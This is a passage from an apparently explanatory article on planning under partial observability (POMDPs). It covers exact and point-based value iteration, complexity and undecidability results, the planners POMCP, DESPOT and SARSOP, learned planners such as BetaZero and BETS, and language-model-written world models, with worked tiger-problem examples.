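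Suppose *h* is 0.01, each reading is 85% accurate, each period of undetected fault costs 1 and a false alarm costs 100. The best level of *p* for raising the alarm is then about 0.98. After a long quiet spell, successive bad readings raise *p* to 0.07, 0.31, 0.73, 0.94 and 0.99, so the operator should wait for the fifth. At 0.94, raising the alarm has an expected cost of 6.1 because it may be false, while waiting for another reading and then acting optimally has an expected cost of about 2.6. If a false alarm costs only 10, the level falls to about 0.79 and four bad readings are enough.

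Krishnamurthy also considers an operator who pays for each reading and chooses how long to wait before taking the next one. Reading more often lets the operator detect the change sooner but costs more, and he shows that the best waiting time is again monotone in the belief.

### Options that change while the agent looks away

The Gittins index requires that an option stay the same while the agent isn't choosing it. In a *restless* problem, unchosen options keep changing, so the agent's knowledge of them goes out of date. Peter Whittle introduced the term in 1988, along with an index for such problems that works well but is not always optimal.

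A radio has two channels. The first always delivers 0.45 units of data per period. The second delivers 1 unit when it is clear and nothing when it is jammed, and it switches between these states with probability 0.1 per period. The radio can detect the state of the second channel only by using it. While the second channel works, the radio should stay on it. When it fails, the chance that it will be clear next period is 0.10, and this chance rises gradually towards 0.50 while the radio uses the first channel.

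| Periods on the reliable channel before trying again | Chance that the other is clear | Average data per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.583 |
| never tries again | – | 0.450 |

A greedy radio waits ten periods, until the probability that the channel is clear exceeds 0.45. The best policy waits only three periods and tries the channel at a probability of 0.30, because a channel found clear will stay clear for ten periods on average. A Bayes-optimal player of slot machines with fixed odds may give up on one of them permanently, but here the radio should always go back to the channel.

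The greedy choice can also be optimal. *Monotonicity of value function for POMDPs* (2016), a textbook chapter, covers options that all follow the same kind of hidden process and gives conditions under which the agent should always pick the option it has the most favourable belief about. For several identical channels of the second type, that means staying on a channel until it fails, then moving to the one that has gone untested longest.

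### Hidden modes

The hidden mode can switch during an episode in the *hidden-mode MDP* of Choi and colleagues, but not in the latent MDP of Kwon and colleagues. The agent's belief still covers only the modes, but each update also needs a prediction step to account for a possible switch.

Because the modes switch independently of the agent's actions, the model needs fewer probabilities than a general POMDP. With three modes, ten visible states and five actions, it has 1,500 transition probabilities and nine switching probabilities, while a general POMDP over the 30 combinations of mode and state has 4,500.

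The smallest example has two slot machines. In one mode machine A wins 85% of the time and machine B 15%, and in the other mode the rates are reversed. A pull of either machine is as informative as a roar in the tiger problem, so the agent gains nothing by experimenting and should play the machine that seems more likely to win.

If the mode never switches, an agent that has seen A win 20 times needs 21 losses before it prefers B. If the mode switches with probability 0.05, the agent's confidence has a ceiling, so two losses in a row are enough to make it prefer B, however long A's run of wins. With a switching probability of 0.2, one loss is enough, so the best policy is to repeat an action after a win and change it after a loss. This policy wins 65% of the time. An agent that ignores the modes wins 50%, and one that could see the current mode would win 85%.

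## How is an optimal policy computed, and why is it hard?

A computer can't solve the Bellman equation one belief at a time because there are infinitely many beliefs. Monahan credits Edward Sondik's 1971 doctoral thesis and later papers with first resolving this difficulty. Sondik's methods compute a finite list of plans and their alpha vectors.

### Building and pruning plans

*Exact value iteration* works backwards from the last stage. With one stage left, each plan is a single action. To add a stage, the algorithm builds candidate plans by choosing a first action and attaching a shorter plan to each possible observation. It then discards every candidate that is not needed at any belief. Only the remaining plans, called *useful*, go into the next round.

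Discarding the others loses nothing. Whatever belief the agent holds when it reaches a branch, some useful plan is at least as good there as any plan the algorithm dropped. With |*A*| actions, |Ω| observations and *n* useful plans from the previous round, the number of candidates is |*A*| × *n* to the power |Ω|. For the undiscounted tiger problem this gives:

| Stages left | All policy trees | Candidates built | Useful plans |
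|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

With five stages left there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ trees, but the algorithm builds only 75 candidates.

Most of the pruning is easy. Of the 27 candidates with two stages left, 20 are worse than some other single plan wherever the tiger is, such as the plan that listens and then opens the door the roar came from. Two more open a door and then listen. Each of these ties with the plan that listens first and then opens the same door, so the algorithm keeps one plan from each pair.

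With three stages left, comparing plans in pairs is no longer enough. For example, three plans listen twice and then either open the left-hand door or listen again, but each requires different evidence before opening it.

| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Open if either roar came from the right | Open if the second roar came from the right | Open if both roars came from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
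| 0.05 | 5.84 | 5.14 | 4.44 |
| 0.10 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.51 | 2.91 |

The middle plan, which ignores the first roar, is better than the left-hand plan at beliefs above 0.10 and better than the right-hand plan below 0.10. But at every belief, one of the other two plans is at least as good as the middle plan.

A *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, can find such cases. For a candidate with alpha vector α, it looks for the belief *b* that makes δ as large as possible, subject to

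Σₛ *b*(*s*) (α(*s*) − α′(*s*)) ≥ δ for every rival α′,

where the entries of *b* are at least 0 and sum to 1. The number δ is the candidate's lead over its best rival. If the largest possible δ is not positive, the algorithm discards the candidate. For the middle plan the largest δ is 0, at a belief of 0.10. Once that plan has gone, the plan that requires both roars has a largest δ of 0.89, at a belief of about 0.13.

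Rounding error decides an exact tie like this one. This may help explain why, as Kaelbling and colleagues report, the algorithms take longer to converge on the long-run tiger problem when the arithmetic is more precise.

### Avoiding the full list of candidates

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. If the tiger problem had 15 possible sounds instead of two, five useful plans would produce 5¹⁵ candidates for each first action, or about 30 billion.

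The *witness algorithm*, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe, avoids building every candidate plan. For each first action, it starts with a plan that is best at some arbitrary belief. It then changes one branch of a plan it already has and uses a linear program to look for a *witness*, a belief at which the changed plan is better than every plan found so far. The algorithm adds the best plan for that belief to the set and repeats the search until no witness remains.

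Changing one branch at a time is enough to detect a missing plan, because a plan's value at a given belief is the immediate reward plus a separate contribution from each observation. If a missing plan is better than every plan in the set at some belief, at least one of its branches must contribute more than the matching branch of the set's best plan. Swapping that branch alone into the best plan improves it at that belief. With 15 observations and five shorter plans, each plan has only 60 such variants.

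*Incremental pruning* uses the same fact, but it combines the branches one observation at a time and prunes after each step. It therefore never extends a useless combination for the first two sounds with choices for the other 13. Kaelbling and colleagues say it is faster in practice than the witness algorithm and has a similar worst case.

The witness algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, the number of useful plans one stage shorter and the number of useful plans for each first action. This last number can be exponentially larger than the number left after the algorithm compares plans with different first actions, although such cases seem to be rare. An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the number left would prove that NP = RP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = RP, because it would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has a fast randomised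 algorithm.

### Improving a policy instead of a value

Value iteration adds one stage at a time, which is slow when the process has no end. Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, works directly with a plan graph, the kind of diagram that represents the two-roar rule for the tiger problem. Each round has two steps:

- **Evaluate the graph.** Its value from each node and hidden state satisfies a set of linear equations. The tiger graph has five nodes and two hidden states, so there are ten equations, and solving them gives the value of following the rule forever.
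- **Improve the graph.** One round of value iteration produces a new set of alpha vectors. If a new vector matches an existing node, the node stays. If it is at least as good as an existing node in every hidden state, the new plan replaces that node. Otherwise the algorithm adds a node.

If the policy graph isn't optimal, each round of Hansen's method makes it at least as good at every belief and better at some. The method may never reach an exact optimum, because some problems have no optimal finite graph, but it gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finitely many rounds. On ten test problems, it was between 10 and 120 times faster than value iteration.

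It still needs the computationally intensive update in every round. Hansen estimated that exact updates at the time were limited to about 10 or 15 states, actions or observations. Kaelbling and colleagues found the witness algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

### Too many states and too many histories

Researchers often call the two main obstacles the *curse of dimensionality* and the *curse of history*.

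The first difficulty comes from the number of hidden states. Suppose a planner considers only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. There are 11 such beliefs for two hidden states, 92,378 for ten, and about 43 trillion for 100. The number of hidden states can also grow quickly. A machine with ten parts, each either working or broken, has 1,024 hidden states.

With two hidden states, exact planning is much easier than you might expect from the number of candidate plans. After each observation, the best continuation changes only at certain cut-offs in the current belief, and if there are five useful continuations, there are at most four cut-offs. Fifteen observations therefore give at most 60 cut-offs, so for each first action at most 61 of the 30 billion candidate plans are useful. In the tiger problem with three stages left, the two roars give eight cut-offs. Two coincide at 0.10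 and two at 0.90, which leaves six cut-offs and the seven plans in the table. With three or more hidden states, the cut-offs become lines or surfaces that can cross and divide the beliefs into far more regions.

The curse of history is the growth in the number of possible records, which reaches about 60 million after ten stages of the tiger problem. But from an even start, those records lead to only 21 beliefs, because the belief depends only on the lead in roars since a door was last opened. A planner that works forward from the starting belief benefits from this overlap. If each sound had its own accuracy, far fewer records would lead to the same belief.

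### Finite horizons

Better algorithms can't remove these difficulties in general. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is *PSPACE-complete*. The problem is to decide whether some policy achieves a given expected total reward in a given number of stages, where the number of stages counts towards the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

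Finite-horizon planning is in PSPACE because a computer can try each action and observation in turn, storing only the branch it is exploring. For ten stages of the tiger problem, it searches millions of branches but stores only about ten actions and ten observations at a time.

A small game illustrates why the problem is as hard as any in its class. Before the game starts, chance secretly picks one of two conditions, either that at least one of *x* and *y* is true or that at least one is false. Chance then sets *x* to true or false, and the agent sees the result and sets *y*. The agent wins if the chosen condition holds. Because it doesn't know which condition was chosen, it can be sure of winning only by satisfying both, which it can do by making *y* the opposite of *x*.

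Chance and the agent take turns setting hundreds of variables, and there are hundreds of conditions. Deciding whether the agent can be sure of winning such a game is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The POMDP is still small, because its hidden state only has to record which condition counts, whether a variable has already satisfied it, and whose turn it is. The game would be easy if the agent could see which condition counted.

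### Reaching a goal with no deadline

Suppose the agent only wants to reach a goal eventually, with no discounting and no deadline. An algorithm can compute its best probability of success in polynomial time if the agent can see the state, but Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that no algorithm can even approximate this probability in general if the state is hidden. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that this holds even for a fixed error of 1/3. The result follows from a 1989 theorem of Condon and Lipton that no algorithm can always tell a POMDP whose best probability is above 2/3 from one whose best probability is below 1/3.

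The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. From any program, one can build a POMDP in which the agent's actions write out a step-by-step record of the program running. The environment makes random checks on the record, and the agent can't see which one is under way. If the program stops, the agent can write out a true record and reach the goal with high probability. If the program never stops, every record that ends contains a mistake, and the checks keep the agent's chance of success low. An algorithm that could estimate the agent's highest possible chance of success well enough to separate the two cases would solve the halting problem.

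An algorithm can still produce estimates that rise towards the true value by finding the best probability of reaching the goal within 10 stages, then 100, then 1,000. But there is no general way to determine when to stop. A formula for the number of stages needed, given the size of the problem, would make the value computable, so no such formula exists.

Algorithms can solve some related problems. An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, because the answer depends only on which hidden states are possible, not on how likely each one is. For every POMDP, an algorithm can also approximate the highest probability of avoiding a set of bad states forever.

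### Why discounting helps

Discounting supplies the missing stopping rule. In the tiger problem no reward is larger than 100 in size, so with a discount factor of 0.95 everything after stage *n* is worth at most

100 × 0.95ⁿ / (1 − 0.95).

Exact value iteration can compute the value of a 238-stage game, which is within 0.01 of the value of the endless game. The algorithm can often stop sooner. If adding a stage changes the value by less than ε at every belief, the resulting policy's value is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimal value, which is 38ε when γ is 0.95.

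Madani, Hanks and Condon also proved that, even with discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy has a total above a given number. If the best total were exactly 5, no approximation, however close, could rule out that it was slightly more than 5.

The same gap appears for agents that care about risk. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) considers, among other measures, an agent that maximises its *conditional value at risk*, which is its average result in the worst share α of cases. The paper shows that the problem is decidable for total reward over a finite horizon and undecidable for discounted reward. The proof gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, in a POMDP built so that the agent can succeed with probability above 1 − α only if a certain machine halts. If the agent can do this, the worst cases include some successes, and their average is positive.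 Otherwise they are all failures, and the average is 0. Discounting may make the positive average tiny, but not 0. An algorithm can approximate the average closely without being able to tell whether it is positive or 0.

### Structure that makes planning easier

These are worst-case results, and many problems have structure that makes them easier to solve. For example, an agent that sees the state a fixed number of stages late can treat the last state it saw and its actions since then as the current state, which gives an ordinary MDP. If state transitions and observations are deterministic, the agent is uncertain only about the starting state and can reach only finitely many beliefs.

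In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi assume that observations are informative, meaning that at every stage, two clearly different beliefs predict clearly different observations. Listening in the tiger problem has this property. If two beliefs differ by 0.10, the chances they give of a roar on the left differ by 0.07.

Under this assumption, recent evidence soon outweighs the starting belief. If one agent starts at 0.20 and another at 0.80, and both hear five more roars on the left than on the right, their beliefs become 0.9993 and 0.99996. A planner can therefore treat a short window of recent actions and observations as the state and ignore everything earlier. The window needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of states, the number of stages and the accuracy required. The planner can then find a near-optimal policy in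 *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows like *n* to the power log *n*. For *n* = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Golowich and colleagues also prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no algorithm can do much better.

Their result allows the hidden state to change in any way, so it can cover switching regimes. In Hamilton's model of recessions, a growth figure arrives every quarter and separates the two regimes about as well as a roar that is 84% accurate. The result does not cover the two-channel radio, because using one channel gives no information about the other.

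Fijalkow and colleagues instead restrict how the hidden state changes but allow observations that reveal little or nothing. A POMDP is *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The number of states the agent considers possible therefore never grows, and once the agent knows the state, it can track it from then on. They prove that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in these problems to any accuracy.

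The tiger problem belongs to this class if the game ends when a door opens. The usual version does not, because the tiger may move when a door opens. The latent MDPs of Kwon and colleagues also belong, because their hidden environment never changes during an episode. Hamilton's model does not, because an analyst who was certain of this quarter's regime would still be unsure of the next quarter's.

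The algorithm works forward from the starting belief and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success. It drops hidden states whose probability is negligible. It also looks for situations in which the agent can stay as long as it likes, and treats them in one of two ways:

- **The observations there distinguish some of the hidden states.** The agent can wait until it is almost sure which group the true state belongs to, so the algorithm solves the problem for each group separately and averages the results. An agent that can listen for the tiger without penalty is in this position. Its best probability of finding the prize is 1, although no policy achieves exactly 1, because the agent has to open a door at some point and is never completely sure.
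- **The observations there distinguish nothing.** Only finitely many beliefs are reachable, and staying teaches the agent nothing, so the algorithm compares only the ways of leaving. If the roars were right half the time, the agent could only guess, and its best probability would be 0.5.

Since the set of possible states never grows, the algorithm can't keep separating or dropping states forever, and the two bounds converge.

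Another class with good properties is *revealing* POMDPs, in which the agent is certain to learn the exact state eventually. For a broad range of long-run goals, an algorithm can decide whether some policy for a revealing POMDP meets the goal with probability 1. Recent papers on the class include *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) and *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026), which concerns long-run average reward.

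Fijalkow and colleagues' approximation algorithm is impractical because it takes triply exponential time. Its running time can grow like 2 to the power 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is already a 78-digit number at *n* = 3. The researchers do not know whether a much faster algorithm exists.

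## How are large problems solved approximately?

Exact methods find a best plan for every possible belief, but an agent that starts from a known belief will reach only some of them. Most practical planners save work by ignoring the rest. Some compute a policy in advance from a sample of beliefs, while others plan only from the agent's current belief each time it has to act.

### Backing up a sample of beliefs

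Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-based value iteration*, introduced an algorithm that keeps at most one alpha vector for each belief in a chosen set. To add a stage, it takes each belief *b* in the set and builds one candidate for every first action *a*:

α(*s*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) Σₒ *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) αᵃᵒ(*s*′).

Here αᵃᵒ is the old vector with the highest value at *b*ᵃᵒ, the belief the agent would hold after taking action *a* and observing *o*. The algorithm keeps only the candidate that is best at *b*. This step is called a *backup*.

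In the undiscounted tiger problem with two stages left and a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the best old vector after a roar on the left is the one for opening the right-hand door. After a roar on the right, it is the one for listening. The candidate for listening is therefore again (7.35, −16.85), which is worth 3.72 at this belief. The candidates for opening a door are worth −7.5 and −84.5, so the algorithm keeps the one for listening. It builds three candidates, while exact value iteration builds 27.

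A backup at one belief saves more computation as the number of observations grows. With 15 possible sounds and five old vectors, the exact method has about 30 billion candidates for each first action. A backup at one belief only has to pick the best of the five vectors for each sound, which takes 75 evaluations per action. The number of vectors also can't exceed the number of beliefs in the set.

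The result depends on which beliefs are in the set. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.75, the set contains only 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85, and the algorithm starts from a low estimate that is the same for both hidden states. Opening a door never looks best at these beliefs, so the algorithm settles on listening forever, which is worth −4. If we add 0.03 and 0.97, opening a door becomes the best action at those two beliefs, and the algorithm converges to five vectors that give the exact value at a starting belief of 0.50, which is 1.93. The vectors give values that are slightly too low at some beliefs that the best policy never reaches from 0.50, such as 0.74.

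In *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011), the same researchers prove a limit on the error. Let δ be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in the set, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The error is then at most

(highest reward − lowest reward) × δ / (1 − γ)².

The proof considers a belief outside the sampled set. The algorithm kept the vector that is best at the nearest sampled belief, so using that vector loses at most the distance between the two beliefs times a factor that depends on the size of the rewards. Each stage adds at most one such error, and discounting keeps the sum finite.

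In practice the bound is very loose. For the five beliefs above, δ is 0.35 and the bound is 616, although the values of any two policies differ by at most 440 and the true error is about 0.3. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the algorithm would need about 1,760 evenly spaced beliefs, even with only two hidden states. The bound is more useful for choosing where to add beliefs. It still holds if δ covers only the beliefs the agent can reach, so Pineau and colleagues simulate the agent from its starting belief and add some of the beliefs it reaches, roughly doubling the set each time. They found that choosing beliefs at random works reasonably well with fewer than about 20 states and poorly with more than 100.

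### Beliefs that good policies reach

Even the reachable beliefs can be too many to plan over. In the tiger problem, an agent that may listen as often as it likes can reach a different belief for every possible difference between the number of roars heard on the left and on the right. The best policy at a discount factor of 0.75 reaches only five of these beliefs.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on the smaller set of beliefs that an optimal policy reaches. A planner could find a near-optimal value quickly if it were given a modest number of beliefs that included one close to each belief in that set. If the planner isn't given such a list, the problem is NP-hard even when one exists. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding which beliefs good policies reach, which the planner can't know before it has a good policy.

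SARSOP refines a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value together. Its alpha vectors give the lower bound, because they describe plans the agent could carry out. The upper bound can start from the reward of an agent that sees the state. To choose new beliefs, SARSOP works forward from the starting belief, taking the action with the highest upper bound and then the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It sometimes follows a path further because similar beliefs have turned out to be valuable. It updates the bounds at the beliefs it has visited and removes beliefs that no optimal policy would reach.

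The tiger problem shows how the bounds rule out an action. With a discount factor of 0.75, an agent that always knew where the tiger was would earn a total discounted reward of 40. Opening a door at even odds therefore can't be worth more than −45 + 0.75 × 40 = −15. Listening forever is worth −4, so the planner can ignore everything that follows from opening a door at that belief.

Like every point-based method, SARSOP needs a complete model, but it can stop at any time and report how far its policy could be from the best one at the starting belief. This gap is more informative than the general error bound because SARSOP computes it for the particular problem.

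Point-based algorithms made much larger problems solvable. In 2003, point-based value iteration handled Tag, a game with 870 states in which a robot chases an opponent, when exact methods could handle about a dozen states. By 2008, point-based programs were solving problems with hundreds of states in seconds, and SARSOP soon handled some with up to 100,000. These algorithms work less well on problems with many more states than that, because each alpha vector needs a number for every state.

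### Planning from the current belief

POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, avoids storing a number for every state. It represents the belief as a collection of sampled states called *particles*. If 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the belief is 0.85. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe how it searches a tree whose nodes are histories of actions and observations. For each decision, it repeats these steps many times:

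1. Draw one hidden state at random from the particles.
2. Move down the tree from the present. At each history, choose an action and let a simulator produce the reward, the next hidden state and an observation, which together determine the next node.
3. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it. Estimate the reward from there on by continuing the simulation with a simple rule, such as random actions.
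4. Go back up the path and add the total to the running average for each action taken.

The formula for choosing an action in the second step is

average reward so far + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through this history, *n* is the number that took this action there, and *c* is a constant that the designer sets. The second term makes the planner return to actions it has rarely tried.

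For example, suppose an agent in the tiger problem has one move left and believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. In 100 simulations, it has listened 90 times, for an average reward of −1. It has opened each door five times, meeting the tiger twice behind the left-hand door and three times behind the right-hand one, for average rewards of −34 and −56. With *c* = 50, the scores are 10.3 for listening, 14.0 for the left-hand door and −8.0 for the right-hand door. The next simulation opens the left-hand door, which has the highest score, in case its low average was due to chance.

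When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return and receives a real observation. It then moves to the matching node of the tree and keeps only the particles that reached that node in simulation. Suppose 1,000 simulations listened first, with the tiger on each side in 500 of them. A roar came from the left in about 425 of the simulations with the tiger on the left and about 75 of those with the tiger on the right. If the real roar comes from the left, the agent keeps these 500 particles, 85% of which have the tiger on the left. Sorting the simulations by observation therefore gives approximately the same posterior as Bayes' rule, as it does in the BAMCP planner for unknown environments.

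POMCP needs only a simulator that can produce samples, not a table of probabilities. Its choice converges to the best action with enough simulations, but there is no useful bound on the error after a fixed number of simulations. Lauri and colleagues warn that it can use most of its simulations in a deep branch that looked promising early but turns out to be useless. Convergence guarantees that it will eventually leave such a branch, but this may take more simulations than anyone can run.

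### Fixed scenarios

DESPOT, a 2013 planner by Adhiraj Somani and colleagues, samples a fixed number *K* of *scenarios* before it builds its search tree. A scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions always has the same result in it. The tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario.

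At depth *t*, DESPOT's tree has at most |*A*|ᵗ*K* nodes instead of |*A*|ᵗ|Ω|ᵗ. With three actions (|*A*|), 15 sounds (|Ω|) and 500 scenarios (*K*), that is about 30 million nodes at a depth of ten, compared with 3 × 10¹⁶. DESPOT uses upper and lower bounds to avoid searching much of this smaller tree. It also penalizes larger plans, because an elaborate plan may fit the sampled scenarios but do badly in others. DESPOT is less likely than POMCP to get stuck in a misleading branch, but it also pursues promising branches less aggressively.

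### When the important event is rare

Sampling works badly when an improbable state or observation matters a lot. Suppose running a plant normally earns 1 per stage but loses 10,000 if there is a hidden fault, and shutting it down earns 0. If the probability of a fault is 0.001, running the plant has an expected reward of about −9, so shutting it down is better.

A planner that draws 500 states from this belief has a 61% chance of drawing no faulty one, in which case it estimates the reward for running the plant as 1 and wrongly keeps it running. If it draws exactly one faulty state, it estimates the reward as about −19. Neither estimate is close to the true value.

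The belief can also be wrong if sampling misses a rare state. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a fault and 0.001 if there is not. After one alarm, the exact posterior for a fault is 0.49. If none of the 500 particles was faulty, the planner still assigns probability 0 to a fault, and further alarms can't raise it because filtering only copies or discards existing particles. Filtering also gradually reduces the set to a few distinct states, which *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) calls *impoverishment*. If no simulation produced the alarm, POMCP has no matching node and no particles.

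Designers can sample dangerous states more often than they occur and give each sample a smaller weight, or add some new particles at every stage. Both remedies depend on knowing which rare states matter.

Continuous observations cause a related problem. Two simulated temperature readings are almost never identical, so each new node holds a single particle and the planner treats the hidden state as known from then on. QMDP makes the same assumption, which is why it does not seek information. POMCPOW, a 2018 successor to POMCP, limits the number of observation branches so that several particles share each one.

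### Plans of 100 steps or more

Tree search also struggles when the reward is far away, because it has to try every action at every step. In *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, Kim and Kurniawati (2025) instead use a policy that gives each action a probability. The planner raises the probability of actions that do well in simulation but is penalized for moving far from its previous policy, so a lucky simulation can't change the plan much. They prove a bound on the loss that depends on the average of the sampling errors over all updates, while the usual bounds depend on the largest one.

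The planner was tested 100 times in each of two settings. In the first, a drone starts at one of two places in a maze and can't tell which. It learns its position only by touching a landmark, and the goal is about 100 steps away. In the second, a rescue helicopter must reach two victims in Corsica while no-fly zones change without warning. The rescue usually takes at least 150 steps. The table gives the share of successful runs with ten seconds of planning per decision.

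| Planner | Maze | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy programming | 88% | 90% |
| Earlier method that stays near one fixed policy | 30% | 22% |
| POMCP | 13% | 0% |
| Route suggestions alone, without planning | 29% | 0% |

Part of the new planner's lead over POMCP comes from the suggested routes it received from a precomputed map, while POMCP chose among 16 evenly spaced directions. The routes alone don't explain the result, though, because the earlier method and the method in the last row used the same suggestions. The new planner needs a simulator and a source of sensible suggestions, and its guarantee assumes that the suggestions eventually cover what an optimal policy would do.

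### Policies with a fixed memory

An agent can avoid tracking a belief if it stores its policy as a *finite-state controller*, the kind of plan graph that handles the tiger problem with five nodes. Hansen's exact method adds nodes as needed. An approximate method fixes the number of nodes and searches for the best actions for the nodes and arrows between them, which requires a model or simulator to test them.

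The number of nodes in a controller limits what the agent can do. In the tiger problem, a controller with a single listening node can respond only to the latest roar, so when it opens a door, it is right about the tiger at most 85% of the time. It does best by listening forever, which gives a total reward of −20 at a discount factor of 0.95, while the five-node controller gets 19.4. Lauri and colleagues note that searches over restricted policies scale well but often don't show how far the result is from the best.

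Hansen's method also works with point-based backups instead of the exact update. Each round then improves the policy at one or more sampled beliefs without making it worse at any other. This version solved benchmark problems with up to 12,545 states.

The agent can also remember its last few actions and observations. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, treat this window as the state and apply ordinary reinforcement learning, so the agent learns from experience without a model. They prove that the approximation error falls exponentially with the length of the window if every update shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by at least a fixed proportion.

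The ordinary tiger problem fails this condition. If two agents start out certain that the tiger is on opposite sides, their beliefs never get closer, however many roars they hear. The condition holds if the tiger changes sides with probability 0.2 before each roar. Any two beliefs then move at least 9% closer with each roar, so what the agent believed long ago hardly matters.

### Learned planners

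POMCP uses a simple rule to estimate values at the edge of its search tree, and these estimates may be far from what a good agent would achieve. BetaZero (Moss et al., 2024) replaces that rule with two neural networks, one that suggests actions and one that estimates the value of a belief. It trains both on the results of its own searches, as AlphaZero did for chess and Go.

A network needs a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so BetaZero summarises each particle set by its averages and standard deviations. This summary can omit information needed to choose the best action. Suppose that each of two cells may contain an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and either is equally likely. Under another, both are occupied or both are empty, with equal probability. Each cell is occupied with probability 0.5 under both beliefs, so the averages and standard deviations are identical.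 An action that succeeds only if both cells are occupied will always fail under the first belief and succeed half the time under the second, but a network that receives only the summary cannot distinguish the two.

Solinas and colleagues train a network to encode the particles as a list of numbers, from which a second network generates new particles. To update the belief, their planner, BETS, generates a new set of particles, moves each one through the simulator, weights it by how likely it makes the observation, and encodes the result. Generating new particles for each update avoids the collapse onto a few distinct states that repeated copying causes. Training uses the true hidden state, which is available from the simulator.

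The experiments compared BETS with BetaZero and three planners that don't learn: AdaOPS, DESPOT and POMCPOW. The test problems were RockSample, LightDark and PocMan. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect. In LightDark, an agent can measure its position accurately only near a light. PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees little of the maze. All the planners used the same number of simulations per decision. The scores are average discounted rewards.

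| Problem | BETS | BETS without search | BetaZero | Best planner without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 20.78 | 20.65 | 19.79 | 21.45 |
| RockSample, 20 rocks | 14.97 | 13.91 | 11.30 | 10.77 |
| LightDark, light at 5 | 3.61 | 3.77 | 3.76 | 3.08 |
| LightDark, light at 10 | 13.01 | 13.88 | 14.43 | 3.18 |
| PocMan, medium maze | 78.08 | 72.42 | 40.87 | 54.20 |
| PocMan, large maze | 78.95 | 77.47 | 69.87 | 60.49 |

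BETS leads by the most where the belief is complicated. Twenty rocks have about a million possible combinations, and 256 particles cover very few of them. In PocMan, the ghosts' positions and headings depend on one another. In LightDark, the hidden state is a single number, so an average and a standard deviation describe the belief well, and BetaZero does at least as well as BETS.

The comparison somewhat favours BETS. Solinas and colleagues tuned its training on every problem but tuned BetaZero's only on PocMan. With 20 rocks, the planners that don't learn also had to run without the problem-specific bounds that helped them with 15 rocks. Equal numbers of simulations can also take different amounts of time. On the large maze, BETS takes about 2.3 seconds per decision, while its policy network alone takes 24 milliseconds and scores almost as well. BETS has to train separately for each problem,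 and there is no guarantee of how close its policy is to the best one.

### Learning the model as well

All of these planners except the window method need a model or a simulator. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write one. Its system, Pinductor, gives the language model a description of the task, a list of the state variables, and ten recorded runs of actions, observations and rewards. The language model then writes code for the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards.

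To test the code, Pinductor runs a particle filter on the recordings and checks at each step how closely the observations predicted from the particles match the real ones. The language model receives a score and a list of the worst mismatches, and revises its code. After several rounds, a planner uses one of the best-scoring models, and new experience leads to further revisions. Pinductor has no access to the hidden states, whereas POMDP Coder, a similar earlier system, receives them after each episode.

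The two systems performed about equally on five small grid worlds and on the easy level of Minesweeper, where both won 67% of games. The revisions were essential on a grid world with lava, where a single request to the language model produced a model that won 8% of episodes, while the full process won 83%. With three episodes of its own experience, Pinductor performed roughly as well as DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system given the same recordings and a thousand episodes.

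Hidden states did help in a block-stacking game, where POMDP Coder won every episode and Pinductor won 60%. Six and colleagues trace much of the gap to the rule for what the gripper does at the end of the row, which can't be determined from the recordings. On harder Minesweeper levels, where winning takes 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row, planning failed even with the correct model.

Pinductor is not guaranteed to find the right model, and its results vary between requests. When Six and colleagues sent the same request for the block game 50 times, 18 replies contained an exactly correct model.

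## What happens when the prior or the model is wrong?

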